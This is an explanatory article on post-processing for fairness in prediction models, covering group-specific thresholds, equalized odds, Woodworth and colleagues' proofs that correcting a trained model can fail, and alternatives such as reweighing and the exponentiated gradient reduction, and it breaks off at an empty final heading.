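# Post-processing for Fairness: How Well It Works and Why It Is Legally Contested

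## What it means to adjust predictions after training

Post-processing is a way to make a trained model's predictions fairer between groups of people. The operator leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its predictions, or the cut-offs that turn its scores into predictions, so that errors fall more evenly on, say, Black and white applicants. Lenders, employers and colleges use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job or finish a degree, and a model built only for accuracy will generally make errors at different rates in different groups. Post-processing is about the simplest remedy. Critics say it loses more accuracy than other remedies do, and that changing results by group is too close to affirmative action (counting race or sex in an applicant's favour) for schools and colleges to risk it.

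In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) tested ways of reducing racial bias in models that predict which American college students will earn a bachelor's degree, but they left out post-processing. They wrote that such methods come late in the learning process, "often producing inferior results", citing *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). They added that post-processing tends to be "more controversial in practice" because it changes the prediction after training, so educators are less likely to use it, citing the sociological article *Standardizing Biases* (Hirschman and Bosk, 2020).

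Neither citation fully supports the claim it is cited for. Woodworth and colleagues proved that correcting a trained model "can be highly suboptimal" under stated conditions, but their proof doesn't show how often this happens. Hirschman and Bosk compared a risk-scoring tool that child welfare agencies use with the points system that the University of Michigan once used for undergraduate admissions. The points system gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points they needed for admission, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2003. Neither case involved post-processing a prediction model, so the connection is an analogy, which Gándara and colleagues leave the reader to draw. Both objections may still be right, but judging them requires defining some terms first.

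### Scores, thresholds and the three stages

Most prediction models give each person a score, usually an estimated probability of the outcome, rather than a yes or no. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) describe how this might work in admissions. A college trains a model on past students' records (high school grades, test scores, activities) and how those students later did, then uses it to estimate each new applicant's chance of success. Admissions officers might then read only the files of applicants who reach a certain score, called the threshold. A person whose score is at or above the threshold gets a positive prediction, which in this case means "will graduate".

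A threshold of 0.5 is the natural starting point. If the scores are right, six in ten students with a score of 0.4 will not graduate, so predicting "will not graduate" for them is more likely to be correct. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that in general the rule that makes the fewest errors predicts an outcome whenever its probability exceeds one half. The threshold moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a college considered it twice as bad to wrongly predict that a student will drop out as to wrongly predict that a student will graduate, it would set the threshold at one third. The best possible score is the true probability of the outcome given all the information available to the model. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal score, and real models only approximate it.

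Someone who wants to correct a disparity between groups can intervene at three stages. Preprocessing changes or reweights the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to the records of Black students who earned degrees. In-processing adds a fairness requirement to training, so the algorithm searches for an accurate model among those that meet the requirement. Post-processing changes a trained model's predictions, or the thresholds applied to its scores, without retraining it.

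The usual form of post-processing is a group-specific threshold, a score cut-off that differs between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the idea its standard formal treatment in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They defined a derived predictor as a prediction computed only from an existing model's output and the person's group membership, possibly with some randomness. An analyst needs past data on scores, group membership and outcomes to set the thresholds, but can then apply them using only each person's score and group, without retraining the model. This makes the method convenient but also limits it, because a derived predictor cannot recover information lost in the score.

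### What counts as fair

A model can make two kinds of error about people, and the fairness criteria that matter here mostly compare these errors between groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome (the students who graduate) for whom the model predicts it. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the model predicts it.

Hardt and colleagues proposed that the true positive rate and the false positive rate should each be the same in every group, a condition they named equalized odds. If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the prediction and A the group, equalized odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) to be the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires this only for y = 1. In a model that predicts graduation, equal opportunity means that students who will graduate have the same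 chance of a positive prediction in every group, but the chance for students who will drop out may differ by group.

Demographic parity, an older criterion, requires only that the same share of each group gets a positive prediction, regardless of actual outcomes. Hardt and colleagues objected that if graduation rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every student correctly. They also objected that it allows a college to accept well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor, but it may not be the right standard for a given decision, and a model that meets one criterion will often violate another.

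Deleting the race or sex column from the data does not reliably achieve any of this. Other features, taken together, often predict group membership well, a problem that Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding. A group-blind model, which does not use group membership to make decisions, can still make very different errors about different groups.

Eliminating the gap between groups usually lowers accuracy, so practitioners often accept a small one. The accuracy-fairness frontier is the best accuracy attainable at each permitted gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) formally represents every model as a pair of numbers, its accuracy and its disparity, and defines the frontier as the pairs that no other model beats. In terms of this frontier, the claim that post-processing is inferior means that a method applied at an earlier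 stage would reach higher accuracy for the same gap.

### Two hundred students

Suppose a model estimates the chance of graduating for each student in two groups of 100, A and B, and gives each student one of four scores. The scores are correct on average within each group, so 60% of the students with a score of 0.6 in each group will graduate. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, call such scores group-calibrated. The groups differ only in how many students have each score.

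| Score | Students in A | of whom graduate | Students in B | of whom graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

With a single threshold of 0.5, students with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 get positive predictions, which makes 70 students in A and 30 in B. The 70 in A include 50 of the group's 60 future graduates, a true positive rate of 83%, and 20 of its 40 future dropouts, a false positive rate of 50%. The 30 in B include 20 of the 40 future graduates (50%) and 10 of the 60 future dropouts (17%). Accuracy is 70% in both groups, but a future graduate in B is three times as likely as one in A to be predicted to fail.

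This gap arises even though the same rule applies to everyone, because more of B's students, including more of its future graduates, score below the threshold. Benger and Ligett note that this is the normal case, since a single threshold satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds when the scores already do, and otherwise meeting either criterion usually requires rules that differ by group.

Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 while leaving A's at 0.5 switches 30 students in B from a negative to a positive prediction. Twelve of them will graduate and 18 will not, so the model gains 12 correct predictions and loses 18. Across both groups, correct predictions fall from 140 to 134 out of 200, and accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. But B's true positive rate rises to 80% and its false positive rate to 47%, bringing each within about three points of A's.

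Two students, one in group A and one in group B, both have a score of 0.4. Their predicted chances are equal, and the model's predictions are right on average for both groups. After the adjustment, the student in B gets a positive prediction and the student in A a negative one, solely because of group membership. The legal dispute over post-processing starts from this use of group membership.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for everybody would give the two students the same prediction, but it would raise A's true positive rate to 97% and its false positive rate to 80%, leaving wide gaps in error rates between the groups and reducing accuracy to 65%. The error rates can also be made exactly equal, because the definition of a derived predictor allows random choice. If B's threshold stays at 0.4 and A's students with a score of 0.6 get a positive prediction with probability 8/9, both groups have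 identical error rates, and about three of those 30 students get a negative prediction at random.

| Rule | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both groups | 83%, 50% | 50%, 17% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B | 83%, 80% | 50%, 47% | 67.0% |
| 0.4 for both groups | 97%, 80% | 80%, 47% | 65.0% |
| 0.4 for B, part lottery for A | 80%, 80% | 47%, 47% | 66.7% |

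For rules that use only the score and the group, the frontier in this example is a straight line. No such rule can raise the true positive rate more than 33.3 points above the false positive rate in either group. This limit and the two graduation rates imply that the best attainable accuracy is 66.7% plus one tenth of the permitted gap. A permitted gap of 33.3 points gives 70%, and each ten-point reduction in the gap lowers that accuracy by one point. The rule with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 lies on this line, while the rule with 0.4 for both groups lies well below it. The loss of accuracy would differ with other numbers and could be larger.

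Besides accuracy, the adjustment changes how reliable a positive prediction is for students in B. Under the single threshold, 71% of the students in A who are predicted to graduate do so, compared with 67% in B. After the adjustment, the figures are 71% and 53%, so an adviser should trust a prediction of graduation less for a student in B. Benger and Ligett treat equality on this measure as a separate fairness criterion, predictive parity, and point out that it generally conflicts with equal error rates, as it does here.

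### Accuracy, law and use

The passage in Gándara and colleagues barely distinguishes three separate questions: whether post-processing is less accurate than the alternatives, whether it is lawful, and whether schools and colleges can use it. Proof and measurement can address the first. Among the 200 students, equalizing error rates with only a score and a group label lowered accuracy by about three points, but this does not settle the dispute over whether a model trained with fairness in mind would have lost less.

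Whether the adjustment is lawful depends on a distinction in American law between disparate treatment, treating people differently because of group membership, and disparate impact, when a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of college admissions, where considering an applicant's race directly is disparate treatment, at least outside a holistic review of the whole file. If a college leaves race out but still admits disproportionately few applicants from one racial group, that is disparate impact, even without proof of intent. In the example, the single threshold passes 70 students in A and 30 in B, which looks like disparate impact, but the obvious fix looks like disparate treatment because it gives two students with the same score different results. A more accurate method would have the same problem if it also needed to know each student's group.

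Which method an institution uses also depends chiefly on who controls the model. Colleges often buy their prediction systems. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined early warning systems, which flag students at risk of not finishing their programmes, and found that vendors' contracts generally bar a college from seeing or changing the model. Such a college cannot add a fairness requirement to the training, however well that method performs in experiments. Adjusting the outputs is one of its few remaining options.

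## The proof that correcting a trained model can fail

The best-known proof that post-processing can fail is in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), by Blake Woodworth, Suriya Gunasekar, Mesrob Ohannessian and Nathan Srebro. Srebro had helped introduce post-processing and co-written the 2016 paper that defined equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues kept equalized odds as their standard and asked how an analyst with limited data and computing time can best meet it. They showed, among other results, that correcting a finished model can make it lose nearly all of its accuracy.

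Correcting a trained model can fail because a derived predictor uses only the model's output and the person's group. When the output is yes or no and there are two groups, four numbers describe every derived predictor: the chance of a positive final prediction for each combination of output and group. Two people in the same group with the same output get the same chance, however different their records are. Woodworth and colleagues compare the best fair predictor of this kind with the best fair predictor that can use all the features. The difference in error between them is the accuracy lost by correcting the model only after training.

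### A classifier that copies group membership

The first example from Woodworth and colleagues uses only two features. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half of whom will repay. Group A contains 950 of the 1,000 who will repay and only 50 of the 1,000 who won't, so group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time. A second feature, such as a clean payment record, matches the outcome 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, a clean record is equally common in both groups. They write ε for group membership's error rate and 2ε for the payment record's, so here ε = 0.05.

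| Group | Payment record | Will repay | Will not repay | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| A | not clean | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| B | clean | 45 | 95 | 32.1% |
| B | not clean | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

The classifier with the fewest errors predicts repayment wherever most people repay, so it predicts that everyone in A will repay and no one in B will, whatever their payment record. It makes 100 errors, an error rate of 5%. It is also as unfair as possible under equalized odds, because both the true and false positive rates are 100% in A and 0% in B.

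Now the lender tries to correct the model. All 1,000 people in A have the same output and the same group, so a derived predictor must approve each of them with the same probability p. It must also approve everyone in B with the same probability q. The true and false positive rates are then both p in A and both q in B, so equalized odds requires p = q. Every applicant therefore has the same chance of a loan. Because half of them repay, half of the predictions are wrong on average whatever that chance is, which is no better than a coin toss.

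Approving anyone with a clean record is a much better fair rule. It approves 855 of the 950 future repayers in A and 45 of the 50 in B, 90% in each case. It wrongly approves 5 of the 50 future defaulters in A and 95 of the 950 in B, 10% in each case. Its error is 10%, and no fair rule does better here, because nothing except the payment record separates people within a group. The fairness requirement lowers this lender's accuracy by five points, and correcting the model only after training lowers it by another 40.

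The construction works for any ε between 0 and 1/4, the point at which the second feature becomes useless. As ε shrinks, the fair rule approaches perfect accuracy while the corrected classifier stays at 50%. More data would not help, because the argument already assumes the analyst knows the true frequencies.

The failure depends on two conditions. First, the correction starts from the model's yes-or-no decision. A lender who had kept the four probabilities in the last column of the table could still have reached the fair rule with group-specific thresholds. Second, the model had group membership as an input. A lender who trained on the payment record alone would have arrived at the fair rule directly, although in real data other features often reveal group membership anyway.

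### Scores from restricted models

Correction can still fail when the model outputs a score instead of a yes or no, depending on the loss function, the penalty that training minimizes. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, codes the outcomes as −1 and +1. The loss is 0 for a confident correct answer, 1 for a score of zero and 2 for a confident wrong answer. In the lending example, the model that minimizes hinge loss outputs +1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so the score again depends only on the group. The correction then has to give everyone a score of zero, for a loss of 1, whereas a model using only the payment record would have been fair with a loss of 0.2.

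Squared loss, the squared difference between the score and an outcome coded 0 or 1, avoids the failure when the model is unrestricted. The score that minimizes it is then the true probability of the outcome, and Hardt and colleagues had already proved that correcting such a score yields the most accurate fair prediction. Woodworth and colleagues accept this result and note that it extends to every strictly convex loss. Hinge loss is not strictly convex because it is made up of straight lines. They object that, in practice, nobody can learn the true probabilities from finite data in general, so analysts restrict the models they consider, and the restriction can bring the failure back.

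Their second example shows how, with two common restrictions on linear models. The first allows the model only one feature. At ε = 0.05, the best such model uses group membership and gives everyone in A a score of 0.95 and everyone in B a score of 0.05. Because scores don't differ within a group, the correction has to give everyone 0.5. The second restriction caps the total size of the model's weights, as in the widely used lasso method. The cap is ½ − 2ε, and the proof covers ε from 0.08 to 0.25. At ε = 0.1, where group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time and the payment record 80%, the cap is 0.3 and the best model puts all of that weight on group membership.

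| Loss function | Models allowed | ε | Loss before correction | Loss of a fair rule using the record | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | any | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hinge | any | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Squared | one feature | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Squared | weights capped at 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.1525 | 0.1825 | 0.25 |

Losses can be compared across each row, but not down a column when they are of different kinds. The damage is much milder in the last row than in the others. (The paper gives a looser bound of about 0.24 for the fair rule there, but the rule's loss works out to 0.1825.) This version is also fragile. At ε = 0.05 the cap is 0.4, and the best model puts some weight on the payment record, so the score is no longer a pure copy of group membership and the argument fails. Both restricted examples need a limit so tight that the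 model can use only one feature, and they need group membership to be the most useful feature.

### Why the proposed remedy still ends with a correction

From these examples, Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a fair and accurate predictor in general requires building fairness into training. Writers who cite the paper against post-processing usually omit its next recommendation, a two-step procedure that ends with a post hoc correction.

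Woodworth and colleagues first had to relax the goal, because exact equality cannot be achieved on a sample. If a sample contains two people from one group who will repay and three from the other, the true positive rate can be 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second. The rates can match only if the model approves all five people or none. They therefore call a predictor α-discriminatory if neither its true positive rate nor its false positive rate differs between groups by more than α.

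Even checking whether a classifier is fair takes a lot of data. Their test can tell a perfectly fair classifier from one with a ten-point gap, with a 5% chance of error, if the sample has about 207,000 people and the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 5% of the population. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a smaller sample will often be enough. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the sample the guarantee requires, and halving the share of the rarest combination doubles it.

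The procedure splits the data in two. The analyst uses the first half for in-processing, picking the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose gap on that half is below a small tolerance. The analyst then uses the second half for post-processing in the sense of Hardt and colleagues, fitting the best derived predictor from that classifier's output and the group labels, again under a small tolerance.

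The second step is there because the first can pick a classifier that looks fair by luck. Suppose one candidate makes mistakes at the same low rate for everybody, and a thousand unfair ones make mistakes only on future repayers in one small group. Few people from that group appear in the sample, so at least one of the thousand will probably make no mistakes on them. That classifier has no errors and no gap in the sample, so the first step selects it. Woodworth and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that in a case built like this, with probability at least one half, the selected classifier has a true gap of at least 3 log((H − 1)/5) / (4nP), where H is the number of candidates, n the sample size and P the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. With 1,001 candidates, 1,000 people and P = 5%, that is about eight percentage points.

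The correction has no such freedom, since it chooses only four numbers. By Theorem 1, the whole procedure's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier in the class by at most a constant times √((V + log 1/δ)/(nP)), and its gap between groups is at most a constant times √((log 1/δ)/(nP)). Here δ is the permitted chance of failure and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. V appears only in the bound on error, so a more complex model needs more data to be accurate but not to be fair. Up to constants, guaranteeing a given gap takes no more data than their test needs to detect it.

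For the first step alone, Woodworth and colleagues' upper bound on the gap does grow with V, and they take Theorem 2 as a sign that this bound is about right. The match isn't exact, because the gap in Theorem 2 shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the upper bound only in proportion to 1/√n. But Theorem 2 still shows that complexity can make a model trained to be fair less fair than it looks.

The correction also adds little error when the classifier is already nearly fair. By Lemma 4, making an α-discriminatory classifier exactly fair adds at most α to its error. The corrected classifier in the proof gives both groups the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates. Neither rate moves by more than α in either group, so the share of wrong predictions cannot rise by more than α. Among the two hundred students described earlier, thresholds of 0.5 for A and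 0.4 for B left a gap of 3.3 points. The best exact correction of those yes-or-no predictions lowers accuracy from 67.0% to 66.1%, a drop of 0.9 points, which is within the lemma's limit of 3.3.

Woodworth and colleagues add that the second step is useful in practice because the analyst can repeat it as new records arrive. The later paper *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) keeps this design for a harder problem, in which the analyst sees only a privacy-protected version of each person's group. Its method also ends with a modified form of Hardt and colleagues' correction on a second sample.

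### The cost of computing a fair model

Nobody knows how to carry out the first step efficiently. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is intractable for almost any interesting class of models, even without a fairness requirement. The usual workaround is to train a linear model on a convex loss, which stands in for the error count and can be minimized quickly. But requiring a linear score to satisfy equalized odds at every threshold is so strict that often only a constant score will pass.

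Woodworth and colleagues therefore tried the mildest version they could, in which only the final yes or no has to be fair. Theorem 3 says that even this is hard. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee both a hinge loss within 1/8 of the best fair linear model's and a gap between groups below 1/8. (The theorem as printed refers to exponential time, but the proof establishes the weaker claim that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.)

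The proof turns a known hard problem, agnostic learning of halfspaces, into a fairness problem. The hard problem is to find a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule when even the best one makes mistakes. Woodworth and colleagues place the hard data in a small group with 1/16 of the population. Everyone else belongs to a second group whose data sit on two points, arranged so that an obvious rule there has exactly the same error rates as the best linear rule has on the hard data. A predictor with a low loss must do well on the large, easy group. Equalized odds then requires similar error rates in the small group, so the predictor must also do well on the hard data. If the best linear rule errs less than 10% of the time, an efficient fair learner would yield a rule with an error below 47.5% on the hard data. The computer scientist Amit Daniely had proved that even beating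 a coin toss by this margin is intractable, given one further assumption.

The assumption concerns random K-XOR formulas, which are long lists of equations that each fix whether the sum of K yes-or-no variables is odd or even. Refuting such a list means certifying that no assignment of the variables comes close to satisfying all of it. Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can do this when there are too few equations. The assumption is unproved, but there is some evidence for it. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, describes strong refutation as significantly harder than the related task of telling a noisy but solvable list from a random one. The paper cites lower bounds for one powerful family of algorithms as evidence that no efficient method exists when equations are scarce. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bangachev also mentions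 a recent algorithm for a similar problem that does better than bounds of this type predict.

*Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) still describes agnostic learning of halfspaces as computationally hard, at least when nothing can be assumed about how the features are distributed. For well-behaved distributions such as the Gaussian, known algorithms can get as close as desired to the accuracy of the best halfspace, but the computation required grows steeply as the gap shrinks. Theorem 3 is also a worst-case result, and real data may be easier.

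The theorem applies to every efficient method, including post-processing, so it doesn't favour either side. But it does change how to read the earlier examples. The fair rule in the lending example is easy to find because there are only two features. In general, no known algorithm can reliably find the best fair model, so an institution can only choose between an imperfect correction and imperfect fair training.

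### A weaker criterion that makes correction free

Woodworth and colleagues found equalized odds too hard to train for, so they proposed a weaker substitute, equalized correlations. A score R satisfies it if cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A), where A is the group, Y the outcome, cov the covariance and var the variance. The score may be correlated with group membership only to the extent that both are correlated with the outcome. For a linear model this is a single linear equation in the weights, so adding it to training takes almost no extra computing time.

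The case against post-processing does not hold under this criterion, where Woodworth and colleagues write that there is "no penalty" for training first and correcting afterwards. Theorem 5 gives the best fair linear model under squared loss as R* = R̂ − c(A − R̂ · cov(Y, A)/var(Y)), where R̂ is the score of the best ordinary linear model and c is a constant that depends only on the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y. An analyst can compute R* without seeing the other features.

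In the lending example, with every variable coded as −1 or +1 and X standing for the payment record, the best linear model at ε = 0.05 is R̂ = 0.316X + 0.673A, and c is 1.705. The correction multiplies the score by about 2.53 and subtracts 1.705A, which cancels the group term and leaves R* = 0.8X. This is the fair rule from the first example, which has a 10% error. Correcting the yes-or-no classifier could not produce it. The linear model had no cap on its weights, so its score still depended on the payment record.

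Equalized correlations is easier to enforce than equalized odds, but it is also a weaker criterion. It restricts one average relationship between score, group and outcome, so a model can satisfy it while its error rates at a particular threshold still differ between groups. Woodworth and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that the two criteria coincide for linear models when the features, group and outcome are jointly Gaussian. Race and sex cannot meet that condition when they are recorded as categories.

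### How bad the failure can be

The examples show that correcting a model after training can be disastrous on at least one distribution. Lemma 4 limits how far an ordinary model can fall short. The most accurate classifier in a class makes no more errors than the best fair classifier in that class, because it is chosen without the fairness constraint. Correcting it raises its error rate by at most its gap between groups, so the corrected version trails the best fair classifier by at most that gap. A classifier with a five-point gap loses at most five points by being corrected late, but the copying classifier's gap was 100 points, so the lemma guaranteed nothing. The limit strictly holds only for a classifier that minimizes errors, which training in practice only approximates.

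The loss in the lending example shrinks when the groups are less extreme. Suppose a share a of group A and a share 1 − a of group B repay, and the payment record matches the outcome with frequency x. If x is larger than a, the most accurate classifier uses the payment record and is fair without correction. If x is smaller than a, the most accurate classifier predicts from group membership alone, and correcting it after training lowers accuracy by x − ½, which is always less than a − ½. With repayment rates of 60% and 40%, like the graduation rates of the two groups of students, the loss is therefore less than 10 points. A 40-point loss requires that more than 90% of one group and less than 10% of the other repay.

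Woodworth and colleagues are less emphatic by the end of the paper, writing only that post hoc correction "might not be optimal". Their proof supports that claim and the stronger one that the shortfall can be very large. But the paper contains no experiments on real data, so it cannot support the word "often" in Gándara and colleagues' criticism.

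## The case for correcting the data or the training instead

Woodworth and colleagues showed that a model may discard the information a fair rule needs before its output is corrected. Another reason to intervene earlier is that unfairness can start in the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records show companies systematically favouring white men for senior posts. A model trained on those records will copy the preference, because doing so helps it predict whom companies hired. Adjusting the output leaves the cause in place, so Kamiran and Calders propose cleaning the records first and then training an ordinary model on them.

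For the same reason, supporters worry less about a loss of measured accuracy. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model that matches them less closely may be better. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues write in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) that lower accuracy "may actually be the desired result" when the accuracy came from past discrimination. This argument is stronger for hiring decisions, which record an employer's judgement, than for graduation, which a college observes directly.

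The other reason is that correcting the data or the training can avoid the need to ask a new applicant's race or sex. These methods need group labels in the training data, but most produce a model that works without them. Kamiran and Calders think it contradictory to use group membership to make decisions that should not depend on it. They also warn that the model's user might be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination". Keswani and Celis (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, call the principle that decisions should not use group membership anti-classification. They describe it as simple and politically palatable, but argue that it often leaves older inequalities untouched. How much legal weight a group-blind decision carries is a separate dispute.

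### Reweighing the records

One of Kamiran and Calders's methods, reweighing, leaves every record as it is and changes only how much each one counts in training. A person in group a with outcome y gets the weight

W(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

Each person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. In the paper's example, companies accepted four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. Half the applicants were women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted women should make up 30% of the records, but they make up only 20%. Each accepted woman therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A rejected woman gets 0.67, an accepted man 0.75 and a rejected man 2.

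The same formula gives these weights for the two hundred students:

| Group and outcome | Students | Number if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, graduated | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |
| A, dropped out | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, graduated | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, dropped out | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group graduates, so group membership alone no longer predicts the outcome. What a new model learns from the weighted records depends on its inputs. Suppose these are the student's old score and group. The weights multiply the odds of graduating by two thirds in A and by one and a half in B, so a student in A with an old score of 0.6 now scores 0.5, and so does a student in B with an old score of 0.4. A single threshold of 0.5 on the new scores therefore reproduces the group-specific thresholds, passing exactly the students who passed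 before with thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B.

If the model's only input is the old score, training on the weighted records changes scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.24, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.76. The same 70 students in A and 30 in B still pass, so the gaps in error rates do not change. In this example, reweighing works only if the model's inputs include the group or a proxy for it.

Kamiran and Calders also tried stronger changes to the data. Their "massaging" method alters the recorded outcomes of borderline cases. Among the two hundred students, it would relabel ten of A's graduates as dropouts and ten of B's dropouts as graduates. Another method, preferential sampling, deletes or duplicates borderline records. They tested all of these methods on American census data, using it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In that data, the share of men who do is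 19.45 points higher than the share of women. Deleting the sex column barely changed a decision tree's gap between men and women, which went from 16.48 points to 16.65. Preferential sampling cut the tree's gap to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%, although this tree could still use sex when predicting. For a nearest-neighbour classifier that could not use sex, the same method cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11.

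Kamiran and Calders also studied post-processing with group-specific cut-offs on a model's score, and called the results "top-lines". They conceded that a method without access to group membership cannot in theory outperform these results, because it has less information. They ruled the cut-offs out because they use group membership at the moment of decision, not because they are inaccurate.

### Aligning the features

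Feldman and colleagues change the features in a dataset but not the outcomes. They aim to satisfy the 80% rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline under which no group's selection rate should be below four fifths of the highest group's rate. They prove that a classifier can break this rule on a given dataset only if the other features predict group membership well enough, so a model trained on features that don't predict the group can't have a large disparate impact.

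Their repair procedure, usually called the disparate impact remover, handles one numerical feature at a time. The analyst ranks each person within their own group on that feature, then replaces the person's value with the median of the values at that rank across all groups. Everyone keeps their place within their own group, and the feature ends up with the same distribution in all groups.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so they have the same rank within their groups. Both get the median of the two scores, which with only two groups is the midpoint, 625. The repaired scores average 475 in each group.

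An analyst can also move people only part of the way. At a repair level of one half, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. Partial repair is useful because full repair can greatly reduce a model's performance. Feldman and colleagues measured performance as one minus the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, so a coin toss scores 50%. Full repair lowered performance from about 74% to 72% on the census income data. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, with age as the protected attribute, performance fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than a coin toss. They reported better accuracy at any given level of fairness than three earlier methods, none of which was post-processing.

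The remover still uses group membership. A model trained on repaired scores needs new applicants' scores to be repaired too, and the repair depends on the applicant's group. A man with 500 would enter the model as 625, but a woman with 500, who is half a standard deviation below the women's average, would enter as 437.5. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the repair step needs the group label. They suggest that an institution could instead rank people within another category that correlates with race, as Texas does when its public university admits the top tenth of each high school's class. Repairing each feature separately can also leave combinations of features that still reveal the group.

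### Training as a game over the price of unfairness

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) argued that cleaning the data once, for use with any later model, gives no control over how fair that model will be. They objected that post-processing needs the protected attribute at decision time and isn't guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier. They proposed an in-processing method instead, the exponentiated gradient reduction, which can use almost any existing training algorithm without modifying it.

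The analyst first writes fairness as a list of limits. For demographic parity, each group's share of positive predictions may differ from the overall share by at most a small tolerance, in either direction. Each limit then gets a price, λ, and the total cost of a classifier is its error rate plus the price of each limit times the amount by which the classifier exceeds it:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ · (γₖ(Q) − cₖ).

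Here Q is the classifier, γₖ the measured gap and cₖ the permitted one. Two players compete over this cost. A learner picks classifiers to make it small, and an opponent, whom *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes as an auditor, sets the prices to make it large. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. The auditor starts with equal prices on all limits.
2. The learner trains the classifier that is cheapest at the current prices. The prices enter only as a different penalty for each person and prediction, so ordinary training software that accepts weighted examples can do this.
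3. The auditor measures the new classifier's gaps and raises the price of each limit it breaks. Prices grow exponentially with the accumulated violation, which gives the method its name, and a cap on their total keeps them finite.
4. The two repeat this until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

In the example of the two hundred students, suppose the auditor finds too many positive predictions in A and too few in B, and sets a net penalty of 0.1 on each gap. Because each group is half the population, this adds 0.2 to the loss for every positive prediction in A and subtracts 0.2 from the loss for every one in B. For a student in A with a 60% chance of graduating, a positive prediction now has an expected loss of 0.6, which is 0.4 from expected error plus the added 0.2. A negative prediction also has an expected loss of 0.6, so the two are tied. The penalty has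 therefore moved A's threshold to 0.6 and B's to 0.4, provided the learner has group membership as an input. Without that input, the learner has to find other features that carry the same information.

The final rule averages all the rounds, so after a 50-round game it picks one of the 50 classifiers at random for each person. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) objects that a loan applicant could then apply repeatedly until the answer changed. The same objection applies to post-processing rules that decide some cases by lottery. Agarwal and colleagues offer a non-random version that tries a grid of penalties for unfairness and keeps the best single classifier, though this loses some accuracy or fairness. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which they consider computationally prohibitive.

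Agarwal and colleagues prove that the rule's error approaches that of the best fair classifier in the chosen family as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. This kind of training problem is intractable in the worst case, so in practice the learner uses standard methods that usually do well, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

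### How the reduction compared with post-processing

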